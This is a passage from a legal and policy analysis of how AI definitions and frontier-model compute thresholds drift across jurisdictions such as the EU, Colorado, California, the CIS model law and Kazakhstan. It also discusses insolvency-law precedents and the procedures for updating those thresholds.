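Among the adopters, only the EU made a change that could plausibly affect coverage. In the OECD's text, a separate sentence notes that AI systems vary in their autonomy. The AI Act makes autonomy part of the test, and recital 12 explains the term as some degree of independence from human involvement. A program that needs a person to direct each step might therefore meet the OECD's definition but not the EU's. But few programs that infer their own outputs would be so dependent. The AI Act's main sentence also mentions adaptiveness, but the word "may" makes it optional.

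Colorado changed the most words in the shared definition, without any clear effect on coverage. Its act refers to "explicit or implicit" objectives, as does the final EU AI Act. Rumman Chowdhury, who reviews Colorado's act in the handbook, considers this phrase broader than the EU's approach, but that is true only of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which she cites.

The three adopters each had six elements to copy, and together they reworded or dropped eight of the 18. Of these differences, only the EU's treatment of autonomy could change which products the law covers.

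Laws can also differ because their drafters copied different versions of the same definition. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, in force since January 2021, is based on the OECD's 2019 text and still refers to "human-defined objectives". Presidents Biden and Trump used the act's definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, so the older wording continued to spread after the OECD had replaced it. The act also describes AI systems as perceiving environments, turning those perceptions into models and using the models to formulate options. A court could treat all three as requirements, although the OECD's definition contains none of them.

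Walker recommends that Congress update the act to match the OECD's current definition. But his proposed wording refers to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives" and adds a sentence about general-purpose and narrow AI, neither of which is in the OECD's text. Adopting it would update American law but also create another variant of the definition.

### The CIS model law and Kazakhstan

The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) is an association of former Soviet republics. Its Interparliamentary Assembly (IPA CIS) adopted a model law on AI on 18 April 2025. One of the law's aims was a common terminology, according to IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025). UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025), a notice from the research institute that drafted the law, explains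 that the assembly would send it to members' parliaments for implementation. The parliaments don't have to implement it.

Kazakhstan enacted an AI law seven months later, on 17 November 2025, and it came into force on 18 January 2026 (Unicase, *Kazakhstan’s First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026*). If the assembly's terminology spread as intended, Kazakhstan's definitions should resemble the model law's.

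A year before the assembly voted, the drafters explained their concept of AI in *Основные положения модельного закона «Об искусственном интеллекте»* (Абломейко, Абломейко and colleagues, 2024), a Russian-language paper on the draft's main provisions. The paper lists four features of the AI that the model law should regulate. The table compares these features with the definitions in an unofficial English translation of Kazakhstan's enacted law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

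| Feature | CIS drafters' concept, 2024 | Kazakhstan's law, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A set of technological solutions that form a complex cybernetic system | A "functional ability" |
| Human cognition | The system can imitate it | AI imitates it, with results comparable or superior to a person's |
| Learning | The system can teach itself | Part of the definition of an AI model, not of AI |
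| Autonomy | The system can act autonomously | Not required; the law sorts systems into low, medium and high autonomy |

Kazakhstan and the CIS drafters could treat the same product differently. Suppose a bank uses a program that recommends whether to approve each loan, and an employee always decides. In Kazakhstan, the program could be an AI system of low autonomy. The CIS drafters wanted to regulate programs that teach themselves without a human decision-maker taking part, so the bank could argue that its program is outside their concept.

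The best evidence that the model law influenced Kazakhstan is personal contact and timing. In April 2024, Daryo's *CIS to introduce law regulating use of artificial intelligence* reported that Kazakh deputies had attended the commission meeting that approved an early draft. IPA CIS also lists Kazakh parliamentarians at the meeting that approved a later draft in March 2025. Kazakhstan's own bill came after the early draft, since Chambers' *Overview of Kazakhstani draft laws on AI* dates its announcement to the beginning of 2025.

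However, the Kazakh bill was well advanced when the assembly adopted the model law. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Sets Stage for AI Regulation with New Draft Law* reports that the lower house approved the bill at first reading on 14 May. That was less than four weeks after the assembly's vote.

The wording also suggests a different source. *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (Tereschenko and Tokolov, 2025) quotes the definition in Russia's national AI strategy, first approved in 2019. The definition describes technology that imitates human knowledge and skills, with results "comparable to or exceeding those of human intellectual activity". Kazakhstan's law has nearly the same phrase about results, and Uzbekistan's 2024 strategy has a similar one. Kazakhstan and the CIS drafters could both have taken the idea of imitating human thought from Russia,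 or from older textbooks.

Kazakhstan's earlier drafting does not support the case for influence either. A draft bill, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Об искусственном интеллекте*, describes AI as an "information and communication technology" that can imitate or exceed human cognitive functions. By September 2025 the lower house's text, Mazhilis' *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025), had the "functional ability" wording that became law. If the undated draft is older, as seems likely, legislators moved away from the CIS drafters' description of AI as a technology.

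The model law may therefore have influenced Kazakhstan's definition, but this has not been shown. The comparison is weakened by the drafters' revisions to the model law between 2024 and its adoption, which responded to comments from national parliaments. The final definition may be closer to Kazakhstan's than the 2024 concept was, in which case Kazakh deputies might have influenced the model law instead. An explanatory note to the Kazakh bill that credited the model law would be much better evidence, as would an unusual phrase or mistake found only in the two texts.

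The assembly does collect evidence of this kind. IPA CIS's annual report, *Информация об итогах деятельности Межпарламентской Ассамблеи государств — участников СНГ в 2025 году* (2026), describes how the assembly's commissions ask parliaments which model laws they have used. In one example, Kyrgyzstan incorporated provisions of a 2025 model law on land valuation into its Land Code. Anyone can check this claim against the two texts. The parliaments and their delegates to the assembly supply the information, and they have some reason to overstate the assembly's influence.

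Part of Kazakhstan's law resembles the EU's AI Act more closely, with similar bans on AI systems that manipulate people subconsciously, exploit their vulnerabilities, score their social behaviour, or use biometric data to sort them by race or political views. Kazakhstan may have borrowed European rules without the European definition of the systems they cover.

Kazakhstan's definition of an AI model would be a poor starting point for a frontier law. It covers software "developed to perform specialized tasks" that can learn from accumulated experience. Read literally, this excludes general-purpose models, the only kind that frontier laws cover. It might also exclude a model whose parameters stay fixed after release. A court would probably avoid these readings, and Article 13 lets the responsible government body approve criteria for what counts as an AI system. A neighbouring country that copied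 the statute without those criteria could end up covering different systems.

Legislatures also have good reason to change a defective model law. Tereschenko and Tokolov criticised the CIS draft for covering the whole life of an AI technology, from research to recycling, and exempting only military uses. The draft also placed broad duties on everyone involved without saying who had to do what, so people who only funded research would have had to ensure public safety. Any parliament that wanted workable duties would have to rewrite those provisions, and might well rewrite the definitions too.

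### Identical words read differently

The word "infers" is in the OECD's 2023 definition and in all three laws that follow it, but specialists disagree about what it covers. Mitchell argues in the handbook that rule-based programs such as ELIZA, an early chatbot, and SYSTRAN, a translation program, do not infer. She says the same of the chess computer Deep Blue, which used statistics but not machine learning. Chowdhury, writing about Colorado in the same handbook, thinks "infers" covers any system with inferential capabilities, whether it uses rules, statistics or machine learning.

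The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the term "AI system" exclude some traditional programs, including a chess program that evaluates positions with fixed rules and has not learned from data. If Colorado's attorney general took Chowdhury's view, a program like Deep Blue would be an AI system in Colorado but not in the EU. Both laws use the same verb, so comparing their texts would not reveal this difference.

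Insolvency law shows how long a disagreement of this kind can last. UNCITRAL's 1997 Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency lets a court in one country recognise insolvency proceedings in another. Recognition is strongest, and automatically halts most creditors' lawsuits, if the proceedings take place where the debtor has its "centre of main interests". The model law presumes that a company's centre is at its registered office and an individual's is at home. It does not define the phrase or specify the date as of which a court should decide where the centre is.

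The outcome of *In re Ran* (2010) depended on the date used to locate a debtor's centre of main interests. Yuval Ran, a businessman, left Israel for Texas in 1997, the year a creditor began bankruptcy proceedings against him in Israel. About a decade later, the Israeli receiver asked an American court to recognise those proceedings. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered where Ran's interests were when the receiver applied. By then he had lived in Texas for years, so the court refused recognition. If it had used the date the Israeli proceedings began, it would probably have found that his centre of main interests was in Israel.

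In *Millennium Global* (2011), a bankruptcy judge in New York instead preferred the date on which the foreign proceedings began. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected that approach in *Fairfield Sentry* (2013). It used the date of the application for recognition, but allowed judges to look back over the earlier period in case a debtor had moved its centre in bad faith.

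A few months later, in its revised 2013 guide to the model law, UNCITRAL instead recommended using the date on which the foreign proceedings began. The guide is not binding, and in *Zetta Jet* (2019) Singapore's High Court followed the American approach.

Changed wording does not explain the disagreement. Congress replaced the model law's "taking place" with "pending" when it enacted the text, but both expressions are in the present tense. The New York bankruptcy judge and the two appeals courts reached different answers under the same American statute, even though it requires courts to consider the model law's international origin and the need to apply it consistently with similar laws abroad.

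A frontier definition could have the same gap. Suppose two jurisdictions both cover models that "match the most advanced models", and in January a developer releases a model that equals the best available. Regulators examine it in December, after several competitors have overtaken it. One regulator judges the model as of its release and includes it, while the other judges it as of the decision and leaves it out. Drafters could avoid this by stating which date applies, as California's revenue test does by counting revenue in the preceding calendar year.

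### One definition and different duties

The AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and Colorado's act define an AI system in similar terms but use the definition for different purposes. The convention places obligations on states, while the AI Act places most of its duties on companies and varies them with the system's risk. Colorado's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems used for consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and are lighter for some organisations with fewer than 50 employees.

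A video game whose characters learn from the player could be an AI system under all three texts. In Colorado its developer would have almost no duties, because the act excludes video games from the high-risk category unless they make consequential decisions. The shared definition is therefore a poor guide to which companies have duties. To find that out, an analyst also has to read the definitions of "high-risk", "developer" and "deployer", and the duties themselves.

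States may deliberately attach different legal consequences to the same definition, and this does not mean that harmonisation of the definition has failed. Over time, however, these differences could lead courts to interpret the definition differently. A judge who must decide whether a small company owes a large penalty has a reason to read an unclear term narrowly, while a judge in another state, where the same term only requires the company to publish a short report, has less reason to do so.

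### The chance that ten adopters keep the same text

Small risks of change add up quickly. Suppose ten legislatures adopt a definition with five elements, and each has a 5% chance of changing any one element, independently of all the others. There are 50 opportunities for a change, so the probability that every text stays identical is:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.077, or about 8%

On average, 2.5 of the 50 elements would change, and between seven and eight of the ten legislatures would keep the whole definition intact. A 90% chance that all ten texts stayed identical would require each element to have about a 0.2% risk of changing.

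The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because a legislature that rewrites one element has already decided not to copy the text exactly and is more likely to rewrite the others. In the extreme case, each legislature has a 95% chance of copying all five elements and a 5% chance of changing all five. The risk for any single element is still 5%, but the probability that all ten texts stay identical rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%.

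Legislatures can also copy one another's changes. Illinois had both California's and New York's laws to draw on, and its drafters appear to have reproduced a mistake from New York's. When a legislature copies an earlier adopter's change, the two laws match each other but differ from the original definition. Legislatures may also face the same lobbying or translation problem, which makes similar changes more likely.

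Many changes are also harmless. If only one change in five affected coverage, each element would have a 1% risk of such a change, and the probability that none of the 50 had one would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. The three adopters of the OECD's definition changed eight of 18 elements, or 44%, far above the 5% in the example. Only one of the 18, or about 6%, changed in a way that plausibly affected coverage. Three adopters are too few for a general estimate, but their changes suggest that 5% is more realistic for changes that affect coverage than for changes of any kind.

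The calculation covers only wording. Ten identical statutes could still diverge in the courts, as the American insolvency cases did under a single one.

### Remedies for changed words

A list of permitted changes is most useful while a legislature is drafting its bill. The specimen clause already leaves the numbers and exemptions to each legislature. A list could also let legislatures name their regulator, translate the text and adapt it to local drafting style. Such a list would have permitted most of the changes Colorado's drafters made to the OECD's text, but the EU's change to autonomy would clearly have fallen outside it.

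The list helps prevent accidental changes by drafting offices that edit for style without knowing which words matter, but it cannot stop a legislature that disagrees with the policy. If the list reduced the risk for each element from 5% to 1% in the example with ten adopters, the chance that they all kept the text identical would rise from 8% to about 61%.

Legislatures that make other changes could give notice of them. A useful notice would quote the original and new wording, give the reason for the change and name a product that it would bring into the definition or remove from it. The notice should come before the final vote, when other jurisdictions can still point out an unintended effect. The CIS assembly does a looser version of this by monitoring which model laws parliaments have used, but not which words they changed.

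A legislature will give notice only if it acknowledges that it started from the shared text. If Kazakhstan's drafters worked from Russian and European sources, they would have had nothing to report. Someone other than the adopters, such as the organisation that published the shared text, should therefore also compare new laws with that text.

### Remedies for different readings

Commentary works best if courts have it before they decide their first cases. UNCITRAL's advice on the date for judging a debtor's centre of main interests came 16 years after the model law, and after two American appeals courts had ruled on the question. Lower courts in those circuits must follow those rulings, whatever a non-binding guide recommends. If drafters can foresee a question, they should answer it in the definition, for example by stating that a regulator judges a model's capabilities as of its first release.

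Commentary is better suited to examples. A note to the OECD's definition could state whether a chess program with fixed rules "infers", and a note to a frontier definition could work through the case of a distilled model. The examples should include borderline cases that fall just inside the definition and others that fall just outside it, since there is little disagreement about the easy ones.

Shared case reports, such as UNCITRAL's CLOUT collection, help once courts and regulators start making decisions, but judges who read them may agree on a meaning that the drafters did not want. The *Zetta Jet* decision moved Singapore closer to the American courts and further from UNCITRAL's guide. That may still be an improvement for someone who wants alignment, because a debtor or developer can plan around a consistent rule even if it is not the best one.

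Most decisions about frontier models would not appear in court reports, because few developers are affected and many disputes over classification will probably end in private correspondence with a regulator. Regulators could publish short, anonymous summaries of these decisions. If two regulators had reached different results on similar facts, they could decide whether to change their guidance or ask their legislatures to amend the definition.

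None of these measures would remove differences in duties. A legislature that wants to spare small companies an expensive audit can exempt them without changing the shared definition.

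## Keeping definitions aligned as models change

Two laws that start with the same definition can diverge even if no legislature rejects the shared wording and every court reads it the same way. Developers keep changing how they build models, so governments will eventually have to revise their compute thresholds, each through its own procedure. If Illinois took two years longer than California to adopt the same new threshold, the two states' laws would cover different models during those years.

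American export controls on supercomputers became outdated in a similar way. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. As *Legal Considerations* recounts, commercially available computers soon became fast enough to make the limit obsolete, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

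### Why compute thresholds age

As developers spend more on training, more models pass a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including some that are no longer exceptional. But better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute and stay below the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the laws will therefore burden developers of fairly harmless models and miss some risky ones.

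*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn of the law firm Cravath, collects examples of more efficient designs. One is Griffin, a Google DeepMind architecture that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so using a sixth as many would reduce it from 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^25, far below California's threshold. But one architecture does not establish an industry-wide trend, and the article gives no annual rate of improvement.

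An assumed rate shows how much such improvements could matter. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e each year, then after t years a capability that first took C₀ operations takes:

C = C₀ / e^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. In 2027, a new model with that capability would be below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

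Reinforcement learning can change a model's legal status after its release. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and updates it every three months with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The third update brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model becomes a frontier model in California, although no single update changed it much. The date when this happens also depends on whether the developer counts the compute used to generate the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

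Compute used when a model answers is harder for these laws to handle because none of them counts it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also cites research on other ways to stay under a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models. A law can limit that method by counting the earlier training of the reused parts, but no rule for counting training compute will capture compute used after training.

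### Whether to raise or lower the number

The same evidence can lead two governments to move a shared threshold in opposite directions. A government that wants to regulate only the most advanced models should raise the threshold as training runs grow. One that wants to regulate every model above a fixed level of danger should lower it as methods improve.

California's statute mostly supports the first policy. The California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the review provision, which requires the department to consider whether "frontier model" still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks and might require further legislation. The EU's concept of high-impact capabilities is also relative, which favours raising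 the number over time.

Jurisdictions that adopt a shared threshold should also agree on its purpose. Otherwise, their experts could accept the same facts about training efficiency and still recommend different thresholds.

### Compute as a first filter

In comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, defend compute thresholds but expect any particular number to become obsolete. They argue that developers cannot easily disguise a large training run, and that most models are far enough from the threshold for their status to be clear. They acknowledge that reasoning models get better results by spending more compute on each answer, but argue that with any fixed amount of such compute, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better. They recommend using training compute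 to find the models worth examining and then testing those models' capabilities.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think compute is the wrong measure because it does not capture bias, misuse or potential for harm. They worry that regulation will lead developers to abandon designs that need a lot of compute, or to stop training just below the threshold and release worse models than they could have built. They present the second possibility as a scenario, without giving an example. They also reject tests that combine several qualitative factors, because companies need clear rules. They do not propose a replacement for compute.

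The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ansari also considers training compute useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but inadequate as a whole regulatory system. Nobody in this debate has shown that another measure could identify those models before training. The stronger criticism is that the American laws have no second stage, so an efficient model below 10^26 FLOP never receives scrutiny under them. If only one state added such a stage, the states' definitions would differ in a new way.

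### Who can change the threshold

| Jurisdiction | Who decides | Procedure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission | Delegated act, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Still 10^25 |
| California | Legislature | New statute; the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations | Still 10^26; first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Legislature | New statute | Still 10^26; law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
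| Illinois | Legislature | New statute | Still 10^26; law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | President, with further criteria set by the science minister | Amended decree | 10^26 in the draft decree; final text unconfirmed |

The EU has the most flexible arrangement. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted by statute. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for such changes.

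California's legislature has repeatedly considered giving officials a similar power. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an agency to update the definition each year by regulation, with a board's approval. In SB 53, legislators replaced a proposed power for the Attorney General with a yearly report by the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

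The department's instructions at least favour alignment. The department must take account of similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance. If a federal law or regulation defines the category, the department must align its recommendations with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. Federal guidance does not create this duty. The provision refers to thresholds for managing catastrophic risk, so the department could probably disregard the Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, which bans some deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

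South Korea should be able to act faster than the American states because its government can amend a decree without a new act of parliament. It had already planned a set of amendments on other subjects for July 2026.

### No new threshold so far

None of these jurisdictions appears to have changed its threshold or formally proposed a new one by late November 2026. New York rewrote its definition in March but kept 10^26. The EU amended the AI Act in July. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new rules for machinery and a clearer definition of safety components. The duties for general-purpose models continued to apply, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold.

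California is the most likely to change its definition soon. The Department of Technology accepted public comments on the definitions until June 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first report is due on the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect. If it recommended a new number and the legislature agreed, California's definition would differ from those of the two states that had copied it, unless they made the same change.

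In November, Newsom published recommendations for stronger AI laws. They include mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Neither account mentions a new compute threshold or revenue test, but the governor's office wants baseline standards for "all AI companies", which could extend some duties well beyond frontier developers. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

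Researchers are also still debating which developers California's SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists this among the state's early choices. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps its definition up to date. If California updates the definition without consulting New York and Illinois, the three states' laws will become less alike.

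### Legal limits on automatic updating in the United States

Legislators could try to avoid these delays by tying every law to an outside text that another body updates. For example, a standards body could publish a recommended threshold each year, and each law could define a frontier model as one that exceeds the latest figure. All the laws would then change on the same day. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain in *Defining “Frontier AI”* that American federal law allows this in some cases but not others.

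A federal agency that incorporates a standard by reference in a regulation must specify which version it means. If the regulation refers to the 2027 edition and the standards body publishes a new one in 2029, the 2027 edition applies until the agency amends the regulation. Congress, however, can write a law that covers later editions. Part of its definition of "drug" does this with the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published compendium. Congress also made a private body's toy safety standards mandatory and told the responsible agency to incorporate future revisions. It could therefore define frontier models by reference to a standard and its later editions, which an agency could not do by itself. States have their own constitutional rules on delegation, so the federal examples do not establish what New York or Illinois could do.

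Congress could instead let an agency set the threshold. It did something similar in pesticide law, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the responsible agency declares to be one. The Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is currently easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for violating it only twice, both times in 1935. But in a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. If the Court moved towards his view, a statute would need to explain what the threshold was for. Under the major questions doctrine, the Court also requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance.

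Drafters face a dilemma over how broad to make this power. *Legal Considerations* warns that an agency authorized only to revise the compute threshold might be unable to switch to another measure if training compute stopped being informative. An agency free to define a frontier model however it liked could respond to any change, but its definition would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

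### How long a federal rule takes

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and publish the final version, which takes effect 30 to 60 days later. Economically significant rules also go through White House review, which typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier report several agencies' estimates for rulemaking, which range from six months to more than four years. By their own internal estimates, the Department of Transportation takes 1.5 years on average and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes 3.5 years.

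If training compute for the largest models grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the period since 2020, it would increase about 11-fold in 1.5 years. Even if it only doubled each year, it would increase about 11-fold in the 3.5 years that an average FDA rule takes. Either increase would make a tenfold rise in the threshold out of date by the time it took effect.

These averages cover entire rules, and changing one number might be quicker. An agency can also skip some or all of the procedure for "good cause". In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed this for weekly limits on farm produce sales, because the agency could not reasonably forecast the market and weather more than a month ahead. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A routine yearly revision of a frontier threshold would be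 harder to present as urgent. Congress could solve this by setting a deadline, or by letting the agency issue the new number first and take comments later.

### How EU law differs

The EU has already made the choice that Congress would have to make, by expressly empowering the Commission in the AI Act to change the threshold so that it stays in line with the state of the art. Under Article 97, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect without an amendment to the statute. Preparing a delegated act takes more time, but the final stage has a time limit that American rulemaking lacks.

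The EU's treaties limit this power by reserving the essential elements of a law for the Parliament and Council, just as American doctrine reserves major policy choices for Congress. The Commission can raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, but it probably could not abandon the concept of high-impact capabilities and regulate developers by revenue instead. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power.

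The EU has less need to change its numerical threshold quickly, because the Commission can also add or remove individual models. In the American states, a mistake in the threshold stays in force until the legislature corrects it.

### A timeline with one threshold raised

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, enact the same definition in January 2027 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and each lets an agency change the threshold. In July 2027 both agencies accept advice to raise it to 10^27. Northland's agency takes 18 months, the average at the Department of Transportation, so its new threshold applies from January 2029. Southland's agency takes 42 months, the average at the FDA, so the old threshold applies there until January 2031.

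| Model | Release | Training compute | Northland, 2029–2030 | Southland, 2029–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | March 2027 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| Q | November 2027 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| R | June 2028 | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| S | February 2029 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| T | September 2029 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
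| U | May 2030 | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | Covered | Covered |

At the end of 2028, both countries cover P, Q and R, so their scope overlap is 1. The next day Northland covers none of the three, and the overlap falls to 0. It rises to 1/4 when S is released, falls to 1/5 when T is released, and rises to 2/6 when U is released. In January 2031 Southland raises its threshold, and the overlap returns to 1.

During those two years, P, Q, R and T fall between the thresholds. If R caused a serious incident in March 2029, its developer would have to report it to Southland but not to Northland, even though both agencies had agreed on the same number in the same month. A lawsuit or a new government could also stop Southland's change, and the gap would then last indefinitely.

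Suppose T is an efficient reasoning model that outperforms R. Northland never covers it, and from 2031 Southland doesn't either. The two laws match again, but they exclude a model more capable than one they both used to cover. So a scope overlap of 1 is not evidence that the shared threshold is good.

### Dated versions and a common calendar

The simplest remedy is to give each version of the shared definition a date, such as "2027 edition", and have every law cite the edition it uses. This fits the American rule on incorporation by reference in regulations, and it helps legislators avoid copying an old text by accident. Arizona's HB 4098, for example, has the same compute, cost and distillation criteria as New York's original RAISE Act, although New York has since replaced them. Dates make differences between laws easier to see but do not remove them. Developers might complain about having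 to follow several editions at once, and safety groups could object that a government can stay on an old edition for years.

A common review calendar would address the delay. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at predictable intervals, with set procedures and timelines, so that changes do not surprise companies. Jurisdictions could also agree that a new number takes effect everywhere on the same date, late enough for the slowest jurisdiction to finish. In the example, Northland would have waited until January 2031 and there would have been no gap.

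The governments that can act fastest have the most reason to object to waiting for the others. The Commission would lose much of the advantage of its delegated powers if it waited for American legislatures. During the wait, developers of models that no longer seem dangerous would have to keep complying, and the public would have less protection if the change was meant to lower the threshold. An emergency exception would help, provided that any government using it told the others and gave its reasons.

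### A shared technical body

Governments could also appoint a joint group of experts to recommend a threshold before each review. Every jurisdiction would still decide for itself, so the group would need no legal power. It could publish its evidence on training efficiency, name the models that each possible threshold would add or remove, and state what purpose it assumed the threshold would serve. This would be especially useful to states with few technical staff, since Arnold and Bernardo identify a lack of expertise as one of the main obstacles to updating.

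Legislators may fear that experts will gradually extend the law to ordinary chatbots. To prevent this, Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause, such as one limiting updates to models that are more advanced than any before them in some field or that substantially increase a specified risk. Participating governments could also limit how much the threshold can change at each review. Developers near the threshold would have reason to challenge a recommendation that covered them but not a rival. Countries without frontier developers might object to an expert group drawn mainly from countries that have them.

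A legislature can also ignore a recommendation. California has already chosen to seek advice rather than delegate power, and its first report will be an early test of whether legislators act on such advice.

### The proposal for a definition kept by CAISI

The Center for Data Innovation wants the United States to replace fixed thresholds with a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to develop this definition. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition through a regular process. A single American definition could then cover efficient models such as T, which a compute threshold would miss.

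Developers who want to know before training whether the definition will cover their model would object unless CAISI kept compute as a first filter. Safety groups might distrust a definition written in consultation with the regulated companies. State legislators might see it as a step towards preemption, and opponents of regulation could argue in court that Congress had delegated too much.

Whether the states would follow depends partly on the definition's legal form. If the definition were in a federal statute or regulation, California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with it as far as SB 53's purposes allowed. If CAISI only published guidance, the department would have to consider it but could recommend a different definition. The California legislature would still have to vote on any change, unless the federal law preempted the state's.

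Other countries would have little reason to let an American agency decide which models their laws cover. The European Commission could use its power over benchmarks and indicators to adopt some of the same tests, which would bring the definitions closer without giving CAISI any authority in Europe. The Commission and CAISI would still have to standardise how they run those tests.
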